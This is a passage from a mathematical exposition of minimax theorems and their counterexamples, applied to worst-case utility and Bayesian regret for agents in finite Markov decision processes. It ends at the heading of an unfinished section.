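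Differentiability cannot be a hidden assumption in Fan's theorem, because the theorem allows the non-compact set to be any collection of objects, with no notion of distance or direction. A derivative with respect to such an object would be meaningless. The condition on U* discussed above, by contrast, presupposes that one can move a prior along a straight line and measure a slope.

### Sion: weaker conditions on the shape of the payoff

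A payoff f(x, y) is quasi-concave in x if, for every y and every c, the set of x with f(x, y) ≥ c is convex. The payoff of a mixture of two choices may then be below the average of their payoffs, but not below the lower of the two. The payoff is quasi-convex in y if, for every x and every c, the set of y with f(x, y) ≤ c is convex.

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved the equality of the sup-inf and inf-sup values under these conditions:

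- X and Y are convex subsets of spaces with a suitable notion of limit, and at least one of them is compact;
- f is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in x;
- f is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in y.

Suppose we cube the utility in the two-environment example. For a fixed prior other than 1/2, U(q, β)³ curves upwards as a function of q, so it is not concave. But cubing preserves the order of the payoffs, so U(q, β)³ is still quasi-concave in q, and Sion's theorem applies under this weaker condition. The max-min and min-max values are both 2³ = 8.

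Frenk and colleagues point out that von Neumann's 1928 paper already covered continuous payoffs that are quasi-concave and quasi-convex. Most later authors quote only the version for expected payoffs, and Frenk and colleagues suspect this is because von Neumann's book with Oskar Morgenstern mentions only that one.

Sion's proof uses a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz on how sets can cover a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. He could not use a separation argument because an average of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave, so the sets to be separated may not be convex. In exchange for allowing quasi-concave payoffs, Sion's theorem requires f to be semicontinuous in both variables, while Kneser and Fan require semicontinuity only on the compact side. Neither Sion's theorem nor Fan's contains the other, because a payoff can be quasi-concave without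 being concavelike and vice versa.

### Glicksberg: lotteries over infinitely many choices

The theorems of Kneser, Fan and Sion concern the players' sets X and Y, whether or not these involve randomisation. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended von Neumann's approach, in which the players choose lotteries. He assumed that both sets of pure strategies are compact Hausdorff spaces ("Hausdorff" means that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, as in any space with a distance) and that the payoff is continuous on pairs of pure strategies. The game then has a saddle point when each player may choose any regular probability measure over their own set.

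Glicksberg's theorem does not require f to be concave or convex in the pure strategies, because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probability measure over pure strategies. The probability measures on a compact space also form a compact set if two measures count as close when they give nearly the same averages for continuous functions. Continuity of f then makes the expected payoff continuous in each measure, so the conditions of Kneser's theorem hold. Glicksberg instead matched each pair of mixed strategies with the players' best responses to it and proved that some pair consists of best responses to each other.

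The RAND Corporation paper *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs* relaxes continuity when the pure strategies form compact metric spaces. It is enough for the payoff to be upper or lower semicontinuous as a function of the pair (x, y).

### A payoff with the wrong curvature

Let the agent choose x and Nature choose y, each between 0 and 1 and without randomising. The agent wants to maximise f(x, y) = (x − y)², and Nature wants to minimise it. If the agent commits first, Nature chooses y = x and the payoff is 0. If Nature commits first, the agent chooses the end of the interval farther from y and gets the larger of y² and (1 − y)². Nature's best choice is then y = 1/2, which gives a payoff of 1/4.

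Both sets are convex and compact, and f is smooth and convex in y. The only condition that fails is on the agent's side, where f is not even quasi-concave in x. Against y = 1/2, the choices with a payoff of at least 1/16 are those up to 1/4 and those from 3/4 upwards, which do not form a single interval. The third step in the proof of Fan's theorem fails because no single x does as well as a lottery over 0 and 1.

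Such a lottery closes the gap. If the agent chooses between 0 and 1 with a fair coin, its expected payoff is (y² + (1 − y)²)/2, which is never below 1/4. Nature does not need to randomise, because if it chooses y = 1/2, no x pays more than 1/4. A convexity condition applies to Nature's side too. In the earlier case, Nature could choose only the two one-environment priors, and the gap was 1 because that set is not convex, even though the agent could randomise.

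### The larger-number game

Lotteries do not always help if the sets are not compact. The standard counterexample in Holzman (2023), *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, is a game in which each player names a positive integer. The agent receives 1 if its number is at least as large as Nature's, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent commits to a lottery over the integers. Its probabilities add up to 1, so for any ε > 0 there is a number t such that the agent's number is below t with probability above 1 − ε. If Nature names t, the agent wins with probability below ε. For example, if the agent names s with probability 2⁻ˢ and Nature names 11, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning. The agent therefore can't guarantee any positive probability of winning, and the max-min value is 0. If Nature commits first, the same argument lets the agent win with probability as close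 to 1 as it likes, so the min-max value is 1. The gap between the two values is the largest these payoffs allow.

The expected payoff is linear in each player's lottery, and every function on the integers is continuous. Compactness fails, because a sequence of lotteries can move all its probability towards ever larger numbers and have no lottery as its limit. For every lottery of the agent, Nature has a number that beats it with high probability. But the agent can name the largest number on any finite list, so no finite list contains such a number for every lottery, and the second step of the proof fails.

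Holzman notes that the game has value 0 if Nature may also choose ∞, which beats every integer. Adding ∞ makes Nature's set compact and the payoff continuous on it, and Fan's theorem requires only one player's set to be compact. If only the agent could choose ∞, the value would be 1.

Cutting the game off at a large number N does not reliably show what happens in the infinite game. If both players must choose from 1 to N and ties go to the agent, the agent can always win by naming N, so the value is 1 for every N. If ties go to Nature, the value is 0 for every N. In the infinite game, the max-min value is 0 and the min-max value is 1 under either tie rule.

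A game can have a value without compactness. In an infinite version of matching pennies, which Holzman also discusses, the agent wins only if both players name the same integer. Nature can choose uniformly among N integers, which limits the agent's chance of winning to 1/N. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the max-min and min-max values are both 0, though no lottery of Nature's achieves exactly 0. For games in which each outcome is a win or a loss, Holzman proves that a game and all its subgames, formed by deleting pure strategies, have a value in mixed strategies if and only if no subgame is a copy of the larger-number game.

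### The Sion–Wolfe game

Sion gives a counterexample without lotteries that shows why semicontinuity matters. The agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and nature chooses a number y in the same range. The agent gets 0 if x < 1/2 and y = 0, or if x ≥ 1/2 and y = 1, and otherwise gets 1. For any x, nature has a reply that gives the agent 0, and for any y, the agent has a reply that gives 1, so the max-min is 0 and the min-max is 1. The payoff meets every condition of Sion's theorem except upper semicontinuity in x, which fails because against y = 1 the agent gets 1 for every x below 1/2 but 0 at 1/2. Allowing lotteries restores the equality in this example, since each player can choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives the game the value 1/2.

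In 1957 Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which the max-min equality fails even when both players can randomize. The agent chooses x and Nature chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff depends only on the difference y − x. If the difference is strictly between 0 and 1/2, the agent loses 1. If it is 0 or 1/2, the payoff is 0. For any other difference, including negative ones, the agent wins 1.

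In the Sion–Wolfe game, the max-min value is 1/3 and the min-max value is 3/7. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, restate optimal strategies for both players, and a short calculation confirms both values.

The agent secures 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, and it cannot secure more. If it puts probability at most 1/3 on numbers below 1/2, Nature replies with y = 1, and the agent wins only with those numbers, so it expects at most 1/3. If it puts more than 1/3 there, Nature replies with a y just below 1/2, close enough that more than 1/3 of the probability still lies below y. The agent loses 1 whenever x < y and gains at most 1 otherwise, so it expects less than 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

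Nature holds the agent to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. It cannot do better either, because the agent always has a reply worth at least 3/7:

- If y = 1 has a probability of at most 4/7, the agent replies with x = 1, which wins against every other y and ties with y = 1.
- If y = 1 has a higher probability than that, and numbers below 1/2 have at most 1/7, the agent replies with x = 0. It wins with a probability above 4/7 and loses with a probability of at most 1/7.
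- If y = 1 has a probability above 4/7 and numbers below 1/2 have more than 1/7, the agent replies with an x just below 1/2. It wins with a probability above 5/7 and so loses with less than 2/7.

In both calculations, the player who moves second needs a number below 1/2 that is closer to 1/2 than most of the opponent's probability is. Aspect and Ewerhart describe the outcome as depending on which player can get closest to 1/2 from below.

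The sets of lotteries are convex and compact, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's lottery, so the only condition that fails is semicontinuity, and it fails in both variables. When y = 1/4, the agent gets 1 for every x just above 1/4 but 0 at x = 1/4, so the payoff is not upper semicontinuous in x. When x = 0, the payoff is −1 for every y just below 1/2 but 0 at y = 1/2, so it is not lower semicontinuous in y.

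Changing the payoff only on the two lines y = x and y = x + 1/2 restores a value. If the payoff is 1 on both lines, it is upper semicontinuous, and the agent gets 1 against every y by choosing x = 1, so the value is 1. If it is −1 on both lines, it is lower semicontinuous and the value is 0. The agent secures an expected payoff of at least 0 by choosing x = 0 or x = 1 with equal probability, and Nature keeps it to at most 0 by choosing y = 1/2 or y = 1 with equal probability.

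However, a game can have a value without semicontinuity. Aspect and Ewerhart kept the jumps in the payoff but replaced the 1/2 with another number α. The game then has the value 1/3 for every α between 1/2 and 1, and the value 1/2 for every α between 1/3 and 1/2, so any small change from α = 1/2 removes the gap.

Aspect and Ewerhart also restricted both players to the grid 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. Each of these games is finite, so it has a value by von Neumann's theorem. With the original payoff, the value is 2/5 for every even n ≥ 4 and 3/7 for every odd n ≥ 5. On an odd grid, no pair of points satisfies y = x + 1/2, so they also tried three ways of restoring the missing line of zeros. These gave values of 2/5, 1/3 and 1/2, the last of which is higher than both values of the infinite game. For a continuous payoff on the same square, grid values converge to the value of the infinite game. When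 the payoff has jumps, the gap can be zero on every grid and still be positive in the infinite game.

### The conditions side by side

The table gives the version of Kneser's and Fan's theorems in which the agent's set is compact. In the other version, Nature's set is compact and the payoff is lower semicontinuous in Nature's choice.

| Theorem | Agent's side | Nature's side | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
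| Von Neumann (1928) | All lotteries over finitely many pure strategies | All lotteries over finitely many pure strategies | Expected value of any table of payoffs |
| Wald (1945) | Lotteries over any set of pure strategies | All lotteries over finitely many pure strategies | Expected value of any real-valued payoff |
| Kneser (1952) | Convex and compact | Convex | Affine in each player's choice; upper semicontinuous in the agent's |
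| Fan (1953) | Compact | Any set | Concavelike in the agent's choice and convexlike in Nature's; upper semicontinuous in the agent's |
| Sion (1958) | Convex; compact unless Nature's set is | Convex; compact unless the agent's set is | Quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in the agent's choice; quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in Nature's |
| Glicksberg (1952) | Probability measures on a compact Hausdorff space | Probability measures on a compact Hausdorff space | Expected value of a continuous payoff |

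## The proof for finite MDPs, for utility and for regret

Von Neumann's theorem covers games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. An agent in an unknown MDP does not obviously fit that description, because it can choose any action probabilities it likes after every history. Buening and colleagues apply the theorem anyway, in a proof of a few lines. Their Corollary 2 assumes a finite set M of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed, finite horizon. It concludes that

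min_β max_π U(π, β) = max_π min_β U(π, β),

where π can be any policy that uses the history and may randomise. A second equation makes the same claim for Bayesian regret.

With the omitted steps filled in, the proof for utility runs as follows.

1. The states, actions and steps are finite in number, so there are finitely many histories. Because the agent knows the reward function, its rewards tell it nothing that the states and actions don't, and a history need not list them.
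2. A deterministic policy assigns one of finitely many actions to each history, so there are finitely many deterministic policies.
3. M is finite, so a finite table can list the utility U(d, μ) of every deterministic policy d in every environment μ.
4. If the agent draws d from a lottery σ and Nature draws μ from β, the expected utility is Σ_d Σ_μ σ(d) β(μ) U(d, μ). This expression is bilinear, meaning linear in σ for a fixed β and linear in β for a fixed σ. By von Neumann's theorem, the game between σ and β has a value.
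5. By a theorem of Harold Kuhn, every lottery σ has an equivalent policy that randomises step by step, so the result carries over to the stochastic policies in the corollary.

The fourth step also assumes that B contains every prior over M, which the corollary does not state. A smaller B also works if it is closed and convex. Some condition on B is necessary, because the gap was 1 when Nature could choose only the two one-environment priors.

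### Kuhn's theorem and perfect recall

Game theorists call a mixed policy a mixed strategy and contrast it with a behavioural strategy, which randomises separately at each decision. The stochastic policies of Buening and colleagues are behavioural strategies. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) restates Kuhn's 1953 theorem that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy if the player has perfect recall, meaning that it remembers everything it has observed and done. Two strategies are equivalent if they lead to each possible ending of the game with the same probability, whatever the other players do. An agent facing Nature needs this last condition because one stochastic policy has to match the mixed policy in every environment at once.

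For the agent, a short calculation produces the policy. Take a mixed policy σ and a history h. Let w(h) be the probability that σ draws a deterministic policy that takes the actions in h when the states in h occur. Let w(h, a) be the probability that the policy also takes action a at h. Then set

π(a | h) = w(h, a) / w(h)

wherever w(h) is positive, and choose π(· | h) arbitrarily elsewhere. This is the conditional probability that the drawn policy takes a, given the actions so far.

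When we multiply π's action probabilities along a complete history, each numerator cancels the next denominator, because the state that follows an action depends on the environment and not on which policy σ drew. The product is therefore the probability that σ draws a policy taking exactly these actions. Multiplying it by the transition probabilities of an environment μ gives the probability of the whole history in μ. These transition probabilities are the same for π and σ, so π and σ have the same distribution over histories, and the same utility, in every MDP.

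Suppose σ gives probability 0.5 to "always A", 0.3 to "A first, then B" and 0.2 to "always B". The equivalent stochastic policy takes A first with probability 0.8. If A keeps the agent in s, the policy repeats A with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. In μ1, the lottery has utility 0.5·3 + 0.3·2 + 0.2·1 = 2.3, and the stochastic policy has utility 0.8·(2 + 0.625) + 0.2·1 = 2.3. In μ2, both have utility 1.4.

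The fair coin toss between "always A" and "always B" becomes a policy that starts with either action with probability 1/2 and then repeats it, which requires memory. An agent that tossed a new coin at every step would still be in s after one step with probability 1/2 and after two steps with probability 1/4, so it would expect only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 in each environment. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies at every history therefore differs from tossing a coin between the policies.

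*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example in which a single player without perfect recall plays a game with four possible endings. A mixed strategy can reach the first and last endings with probability 1/2 each, but no behavioural strategy can. Similarly, a player who makes two yes-or-no choices, and has forgotten the first when it makes the second, can use a mixed strategy to say yes twice or no twice with probability 1/2 each, but no behavioural strategy achieves this. If the player says yes with probability p the first time and r the second, its answers always match only when p(1 − r) and (1 − p)r are both zero. Then p and r are both 0 or both 1, so the player either always says no twice or always says yes twice.

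An agent whose history contains all past states and actions has perfect recall by construction. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) extends Kuhn's theorem to infinite action sets under measurability conditions and includes the original result as a special case.

Buening and colleagues state Kuhn's result as turning a lottery over deterministic policies into a stochastic policy, but their proof of Corollary 2 cites it for the converse, that a stochastic policy can be written as such a lottery. The converse is also true and is easier to prove. The agent can draw an action for every history in advance and then follow those draws. No history occurs twice in one run, so the agent uses each draw at most once.

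The corollary doesn't need the reverse direction, though. Write σ for lotteries and π for stochastic policies. Then

max_π min_β U(π, β) ≥ max_σ min_β U(σ, β) = min_β max_σ U(σ, β) = min_β U*(β).

Kuhn's theorem gives the inequality, and von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the first equality. The last equality holds because every fixed prior has a deterministic best response. Since the max-min value can never exceed the min-max value, the two ends are equal.

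Androulakis and Dimitrakakis had sketched a similar argument in 2014. They added the outcomes of fair coins to the state, so that a stochastic policy could imitate a lottery, and concluded that some stochastic policy achieves the value of the game.

### Linear in lotteries, not in action probabilities

The fourth step would fail if applied directly to the action probabilities. Let p be the probability that the agent starts with A, and r the probability that it repeats A after A has worked. Its utility in μ1 is then 1 + p + pr. The product pr makes this neither concave nor convex in (p, r), so utility in these variables doesn't satisfy the condition Kneser's theorem requires on the agent's side.

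Changing variables removes the problem. Let x = p be the probability of starting with A, and let y = pr be the probability of choosing A twice when A works. The utility in μ1 becomes 1 + x + y, which is linear, and the agent can choose any pair with 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ 1. The variables x and y are the weights w from the proof of Kuhn's theorem. The set of achievable weights is always convex, because a lottery between two policies averages their weights, and some stochastic policy has the averaged weights.

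Control theorists express the same fact with strategic measures. A policy's strategic measure is the probability distribution it produces over all observations and actions in a run. According to *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016), these distributions form a convex set when a single controller has full information about the state. For a team of decision makers, the set may not be convex when later members do not know what earlier members saw and did. So the convexity that a minimax theorem needs from the agent depends on both what the agent remembers and whether it may randomise.

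### Which assumptions the equality needs

Corollary 2 assumes more than the equality requires. The separation argument needs only the number of environments to be finite, so having infinitely many states, actions or steps would not by itself break the equality if utilities stay bounded. The agent might then have no best policy, however.

Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, drop the assumption of a known, deterministic reward. In their model, each state produces a random outcome, and the reward depends on the outcome and the action. There may be infinitely many possible outcomes, so the agent can have infinitely many histories even over two steps. They prove the equality for regret when the sets of states, actions and environments are finite and the regret is bounded, though their short proof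 uses only the finite set of environments and the bounded regret. They let the agent choose a lottery over policies from the start, so they do not need Kuhn's theorem either.

The argument also works with infinitely many environments if the states, actions and horizon stay finite. Lotteries over the finitely many deterministic policies then form a compact convex set, and Kneser's theorem needs compactness on only one side. If the set of environments is finite too, the proof stays elementary and both players are guaranteed to have optimal choices.

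Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, make the same choice for bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and learns about their rewards from the results. The rewards in their version can change over time. They assume finitely many possible environments and observations, list the deterministic policies as the rows of a table, and apply von Neumann's theorem. They call their conditions "stringent" and note that more general versions exist but require more mathematics.

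### Two million policies

A finite table can still be very large. If the agent's starting state is fixed, there is one history before the first decision, and each further step multiplies the number of histories by the number of states times the number of actions. With |S| states and |A| actions, the total over T decisions is

N = 1 + |S||A| + (|S||A|)² + … + (|S||A|)^(T−1),

and there are |A|^N deterministic policies. For the two-environment example, these formulas give the 21 histories and two million policies (exactly 2,097,152) of the earlier count. If the example ran for four steps instead of three, N would be 85, and the table would have about 4 × 10²⁵ rows. Five steps would bring N to 341 and the number of rows to about 4 × 10¹⁰².

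Most of these rows are redundant. The count of 21 includes histories that cannot occur, such as those in which the agent returns from the absorbing state to s. It also distinguishes histories by the agent's past actions, even though the observed states determine those actions under a deterministic policy. Min and Russo use this fact to bound the number of policies by |A| raised to the power |O|^T, where |O| is the number of possible observations. In the example, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 sequences of observed states, so there are at most 2⁷ = 128 distinct plans.

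The table has even fewer distinct rows. A policy's utility depends only on its first action and on whether it repeats that action after a success. The possible pairs of utilities, with μ1 listed first, are (3, 1), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 2). Each occurs in 524,288 rows. No agent needs (2, 1) or (1, 2), because (3, 1) and (1, 3), respectively, are better in one environment and equal in the other.

If there are n environments, some max-min policy is a lottery over at most n deterministic policies. This is because the agent's best point in the separation proof lies on a flat face of its set of utilities. The face has at most n − 1 dimensions, so any point on it is a weighted average of at most n corners. It is hard to find the right n policies among the |A|^N deterministic ones.

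Writing the problem in terms of the weights w(h, a) avoids listing the policies. A linear program then has one unknown for each history-action pair (42 in the example), plus one for the guaranteed utility. A best response to a known prior also takes less computation to find than the table suggests, because the agent can work backwards from the last step and choose one action at each history.

But the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. With five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, the sizes Buening and colleagues use in one experiment, there are 10⁹⁹⁹ formal histories before the last action. Corollary 2 guarantees that a value and a max-min policy exist in each finite version of such a problem, but no one could compute them with the table or the linear program.

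### Why the worst case should be measured in regret

The equality can hold in a game that gives the agent no guidance, such as one where Nature minimises utility by picking an environment without reward. Knowing the reward function does not help the agent, because Nature can choose transitions that lead to states without reward.

We can see this in the example by adding an environment μ0 in which both actions move the agent from s to the absorbing state. Every policy collects exactly 1 in μ0, for the first step, and at least 1 in every other environment. The game's value is therefore 1, and the worst prior puts all its probability on μ0. The fair coin toss is a max-min policy, but so are "always A" and the policy that stops choosing A right after it has worked.

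Regret compares the agent with an oracle that knows the environment. The regret of π in μ is R(π, μ) = U*(μ) − U(π, μ), where U*(μ) is the highest utility available in μ. Every policy has zero regret in μ0, because the oracle can do no better there. A Nature that maximises regret therefore gains nothing by choosing μ0. In μ1 the regret is 3 − (1 + 2q) = 2 − 2q, and in μ2 it is 2q. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 1/2, where both equal 1, so the fair coin is again the only good first move.

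For a prior, the Bayesian regret is the average

L(π, β) = Σ β(μ) [U*(μ) − U(π, μ)].

The agent now minimises and Nature maximises. To prove the equality, one subtracts each entry in the table from the best utility in its column. The expected regret remains bilinear in the two lotteries, and von Neumann's theorem accepts any table of numbers, so

max_β min_π L(π, β) = min_π max_β L(π, β).

This is the second equation in Corollary 2. The same proof would work with any other benchmark that depends only on the environment.

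In the two-environment example, L(q, β) = 2β + 2q(1 − 2β). If Nature commits first, the agent can reduce L to the smaller of 2β and 2 − 2β, so Nature chooses β = 1/2, which gives L = 1. If the agent commits first, it chooses q = 1/2, which also gives L = 1.

The utility and regret games have the same solution here only because the oracle collects 3 in both environments. In the earlier variant, where "always A" has utilities (5, 1) and "always B" has (2, 3), the agent guarantees a utility of 2.6 by playing "always A" with probability 1/5. The regrets of the two policies are (0, 2) and (3, 0), so the agent minimises its largest regret by playing "always A" with the probability w that makes 3(1 − w) equal to 2w. This gives w = 3/5 and a regret of 1.2 in each environment.

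Each of these lotteries does poorly by the standard used to choose the other. The first has a regret of 2.4 in μ1, and the second has a utility of only 1.8 in μ2. Choosing regret over utility therefore changes what the agent should do, even though the least favourable prior is β = 0.4 in both games.

### Minimax regret and worst-case Bayesian regret

Minimax regret, the usual goal for an agent that doesn't believe in priors, involves no prior at all. It is the smallest regret that a policy can guarantee in every environment, min_π max_μ R(π, μ). Two steps connect it to the Bayesian quantity:

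min_π max_μ R(π, μ) = min_π max_β L(π, β) = max_β min_π L(π, β).

The first equality holds because, as with utility, Nature does not need to randomise once the policy is fixed. Buening and colleagues prove this as Lemma 2, for any set of environments and any B that contains the one-environment priors. The second equality changes the order of moves, so proving it requires a minimax theorem.

Together, these steps imply that if an agent that knows the prior can keep its Bayesian regret below a given bound for every prior, then a single policy keeps its regret at or below that bound in every environment.

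Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, proved this link between the two kinds of regret for another class of problems. In partial monitoring, an adversary secretly fixes a sequence of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ. In each round the learner picks one of k actions and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on its action and the current outcome. It then sees a signal that may reveal little about the loss. In a bandit problem, for instance, the signal is only the loss of the chosen action. The learner's regret is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single action for the whole sequence.

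Their theorem states that the minimax regret equals the largest Bayesian regret that Nature can force with a prior over finitely many outcome sequences. It assumes only that the number of actions is finite, so there may be infinitely many possible outcomes and signals.

Corollary 2 relies on there being finitely many deterministic policies, which is not true in this setting. If the signal is a loss anywhere between 0 and 1, a deterministic policy has to specify a second action for each of infinitely many possible first losses, so there are infinitely many such policies. Lattimore and Szepesvári use compactness instead.

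1. A deterministic policy picks one of k actions after each possible sequence of signals. A theorem of Tychonoff makes the set of all such policies compact, provided that two policies count as close when they agree on many sequences. Each single choice is from a finite set, and the proof needs finitely many actions for this reason.
2. The lotteries over a compact set of policies form a compact convex set.
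3. Against a fixed outcome sequence, a deterministic policy sees only n signals and makes only n choices, so policies that agree on those choices have the same regret. The regret is therefore continuous in the policy.
4. The expected regret is linear in the learner's lottery and in the prior, so Sion's theorem gives the equality for lotteries.
5. The conditional-probability formula from Kuhn's theorem turns the best lottery back into a policy that randomises round by round.

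The fourth and fifth steps match those of the finite proof, with Sion's minimax theorem in place of von Neumann's. Neither the partial-monitoring theorem nor the MDP theorem is a special case of the other. In partial monitoring, the learner's action does not change what its later actions will do, whereas in an MDP it changes the next state.

Lattimore and Szepesvári's result is closer to the regret equation in Buening and colleagues' Corollary 2 than to Corollary 1, which Buening and colleagues present as a general version of it. In Corollary 1, the first of the two equalities above, the agent moves first on both sides. The regret equation changes the order of moves, and their proof of it needs a finite set of environments.

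Lattimore and Szepesvári used the equality to prove that the minimax regret of a bandit with k actions over n rounds is at most √(2kn), half the best earlier bound of √(8kn). They first bounded the Bayesian regret for every prior, then used the minimax theorem to show that the same bound holds for the minimax regret. The method shows that a policy with this guarantee exists but does not construct it. Min and Russo describe the same weakness in their own use of the argument.

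### An oracle that knows only the prior

An oracle that knows the environment sets a high standard. Buening and colleagues therefore also define the Bayes-optimal regret, which compares the agent with an oracle that knows only the prior:

R(π, β) = U*(β) − U(π, β).

Bayes-optimal regret is never larger than Bayesian regret, and the difference between them is the Bayesian regret of a best response to β. Under the even prior in the example, "always A" has a Bayesian regret of 1. Its Bayes-optimal regret is 0 because no agent that knows only the prior could do better.

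The Bayes-optimal regret is convex in β, because U* is convex and the utility of a fixed policy is linear. For a player who minimises, this would be the right shape. But Nature maximises here, and for a maximising player the minimax theorems require a concave or at least quasi-concave payoff. If the agent in the example chooses q = 1/2, the regret is

R(1/2, β) = 1 + 2·max(β, 1 − β) − 2 = |2β − 1|.

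This curve is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the even prior and its highest points at the two one-environment priors. Mixing those two priors equally does not help nature, because it gives the even prior, where the regret is zero.

For Bayes-optimal regret, the order of moves matters in almost every interesting problem. If Nature commits first, the agent plays a best response and its regret is always 0. If the agent commits first, Nature can choose a one-environment prior, which gives the two oracles the same information. Lemma 1 of Buening and colleagues, which they credit to Lattimore, shows that Nature can do no better than this, so the agent's best result is the ordinary minimax regret. In the example, Bayes-optimal regret is therefore 0 if Nature commits first and 1 if the agent does, while Bayesian regret is 1 in either order.

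More generally, Lemma 3 states that the game has no value if M contains two MDPs with no optimal policy in common. Both orders could give 0 only if some policy had zero regret in every environment, and that policy would then be optimal in both MDPs.

The lemma has to refer to all the agent's policies, including those that use the history. Suppose the state after the agent's first action reveals which MDP it is in, without any loss of reward. Two MDPs may then have different optimal memoryless policies, but a single history-dependent policy can be optimal in both, in which case the gap between the two MDPs is zero.

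The condition in the lemma is sufficient but not necessary. Consider a one-step problem with three actions and three environments, where each environment gives a reward of 0 for a different action and 1 for the other two. Any two environments share an optimal action, but no policy is optimal in all three. Choosing an action uniformly at random has a regret of 1/3 in each environment, and no policy can guarantee less, so the two orders give 0 and 1/3. For finite problems in which Nature may choose any prior, the gap is zero exactly when one policy is optimal in every environment.

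Nature could close the gap if it were allowed to randomise over priors and the oracle saw which prior it drew. In the two-environment example, Nature would choose β = 0 or β = 1 with probability 1/2 each, and the agent's expected regret would be (2q + 2 − 2q)/2 = 1 for every q. When Nature randomises only over priors that put all their weight on one environment, the oracle always knows the environment, so the Bayes-optimal regret becomes the Bayesian regret and Corollary 2 applies again.

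### The right value from the wrong policy

Lemma 4 of Buening and colleagues combines these results in a formula that is easy to misread. For a finite set of MDPs,

max_β L(π*(β), β) = min_π max_β L(π, β),

where π*(β) is a best response to β. The right-hand side is the minimax regret. On the left, the policy changes whenever the prior does, so Nature is choosing among the best results of an agent that always knows the prior. Calculating the left-hand side gives the correct value, but no single policy on the left has to guarantee it.

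This is why Buening and colleagues warn that a best response to the worst prior need not be a minimax policy. In the two-environment example, "always A" has an average regret of 1 under the even prior, which equals the minimax regret, but it has a regret of 2 in μ2.

The distinction matters for an algorithm that searches for the worst prior. Buening and colleagues use a cutting-plane method, which finds a best response to a trial prior and then discards the priors under which that policy has less regret than it does under the trial prior. If the trial prior is β = 0.8, the best response "always A" has a Bayesian regret of 2(1 − β), which is 0.4 at the trial prior and lower for every β above 0.8. The best response to any of those priors has no more regret than "always A", so none of them can be the worst prior. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining set.

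The estimates approach 1/2, but the policies do not improve with them. At β = 0.501 the best first action is A, and at β = 0.499 it is B. Both choices have a largest regret of 2, however close the estimate is to 1/2. Buening and colleagues also prove that if the search uses policies within ε of the best, the lowest achievable regret at the prior it finds is within ε of the maximum over priors. This guarantee applies to the prior, and a policy that is optimal for that prior can still be far from minimax.

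To obtain a minimax policy, the agent has to mix the best responses to the worst prior. It can find the weights by solving the small game in which these best responses are its only pure strategies. Under the conditions of Corollary 2, a minimax mixture always exists. One can check a candidate without using a prior, by verifying that its regret does not exceed the value of the game in any environment.

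## Deterministic, memoryless and shared policies

The proof for finite MDPs assumes the agent can choose any stochastic policy that uses its history. In practice the choice is often narrower, since a designer may want a policy that never randomises, needs no memory, fits within what a particular neural network can represent, or can run on several robots at once. Each of these restrictions can open a gap between the max-min and min-max values, even if the states, actions, steps and environments are all finite.

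### Three classes of policy in the two-environment example

For every prior in the two-environment example, either "always A" or "always B" is a best response. Both policies are deterministic and memoryless, so the min-max value is still 2 if the agent is restricted to deterministic policies or to memoryless ones.

As before, the max-min value is 2 for an agent that may randomise and use its history, and 1 for a deterministic agent. A memoryless stochastic agent plays A with the same probability p whenever it is in s. In μ1 it is still in s after one step with probability p and after two steps with probability p², so its utility is 1 + p + p². In μ2 its utility is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)². The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the agent's worst-case utility is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/2, which guarantees it 1.75.

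| Policies the agent may use | Max-min value | Min-max value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, using the history | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Memoryless, stochastic | 1.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Deterministic | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the memoryless agent, the probabilities p form a compact interval, and utility is continuous in p and linear in the prior. The only condition that fails is concavity in p. If μ1 has probability β, the utility is

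U(p, β) = p² + (4β − 3)p + 3 − 2β,

which curves upwards in p for every prior. At the even prior it equals 2 at p = 0 and p = 1 but dips to 1.75 halfway between them. The values of p with a utility of at least 2 are then just the two endpoints, so the utility is not even quasi-concave, and Sion's theorem does not apply either. The same kind of dip occurs for every β strictly between 1/4 and 3/4.

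Letting this agent's action probabilities depend on the time step would not help it. If it plays A with probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second, its utilities are 1 + p₁ + p₁p₂ in μ1 and 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) in μ2. For a given p₂, these are equal when p₁ = (2 − p₂)/3, and both are then 1 + (2 + p₂ − p₂²)/3. This value is largest at p₂ = 1/2, where it is 1.75 again.

The gap grows with the horizon. Over T steps, an agent that plays A with a constant probability can guarantee 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(T−1), which is always less than 2. The min-max value is (T + 1)/2, because "always A" collects T in one environment and 1 in the other. With ten steps, the two values are about 1.998 and 5.5.

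### What a lottery would add

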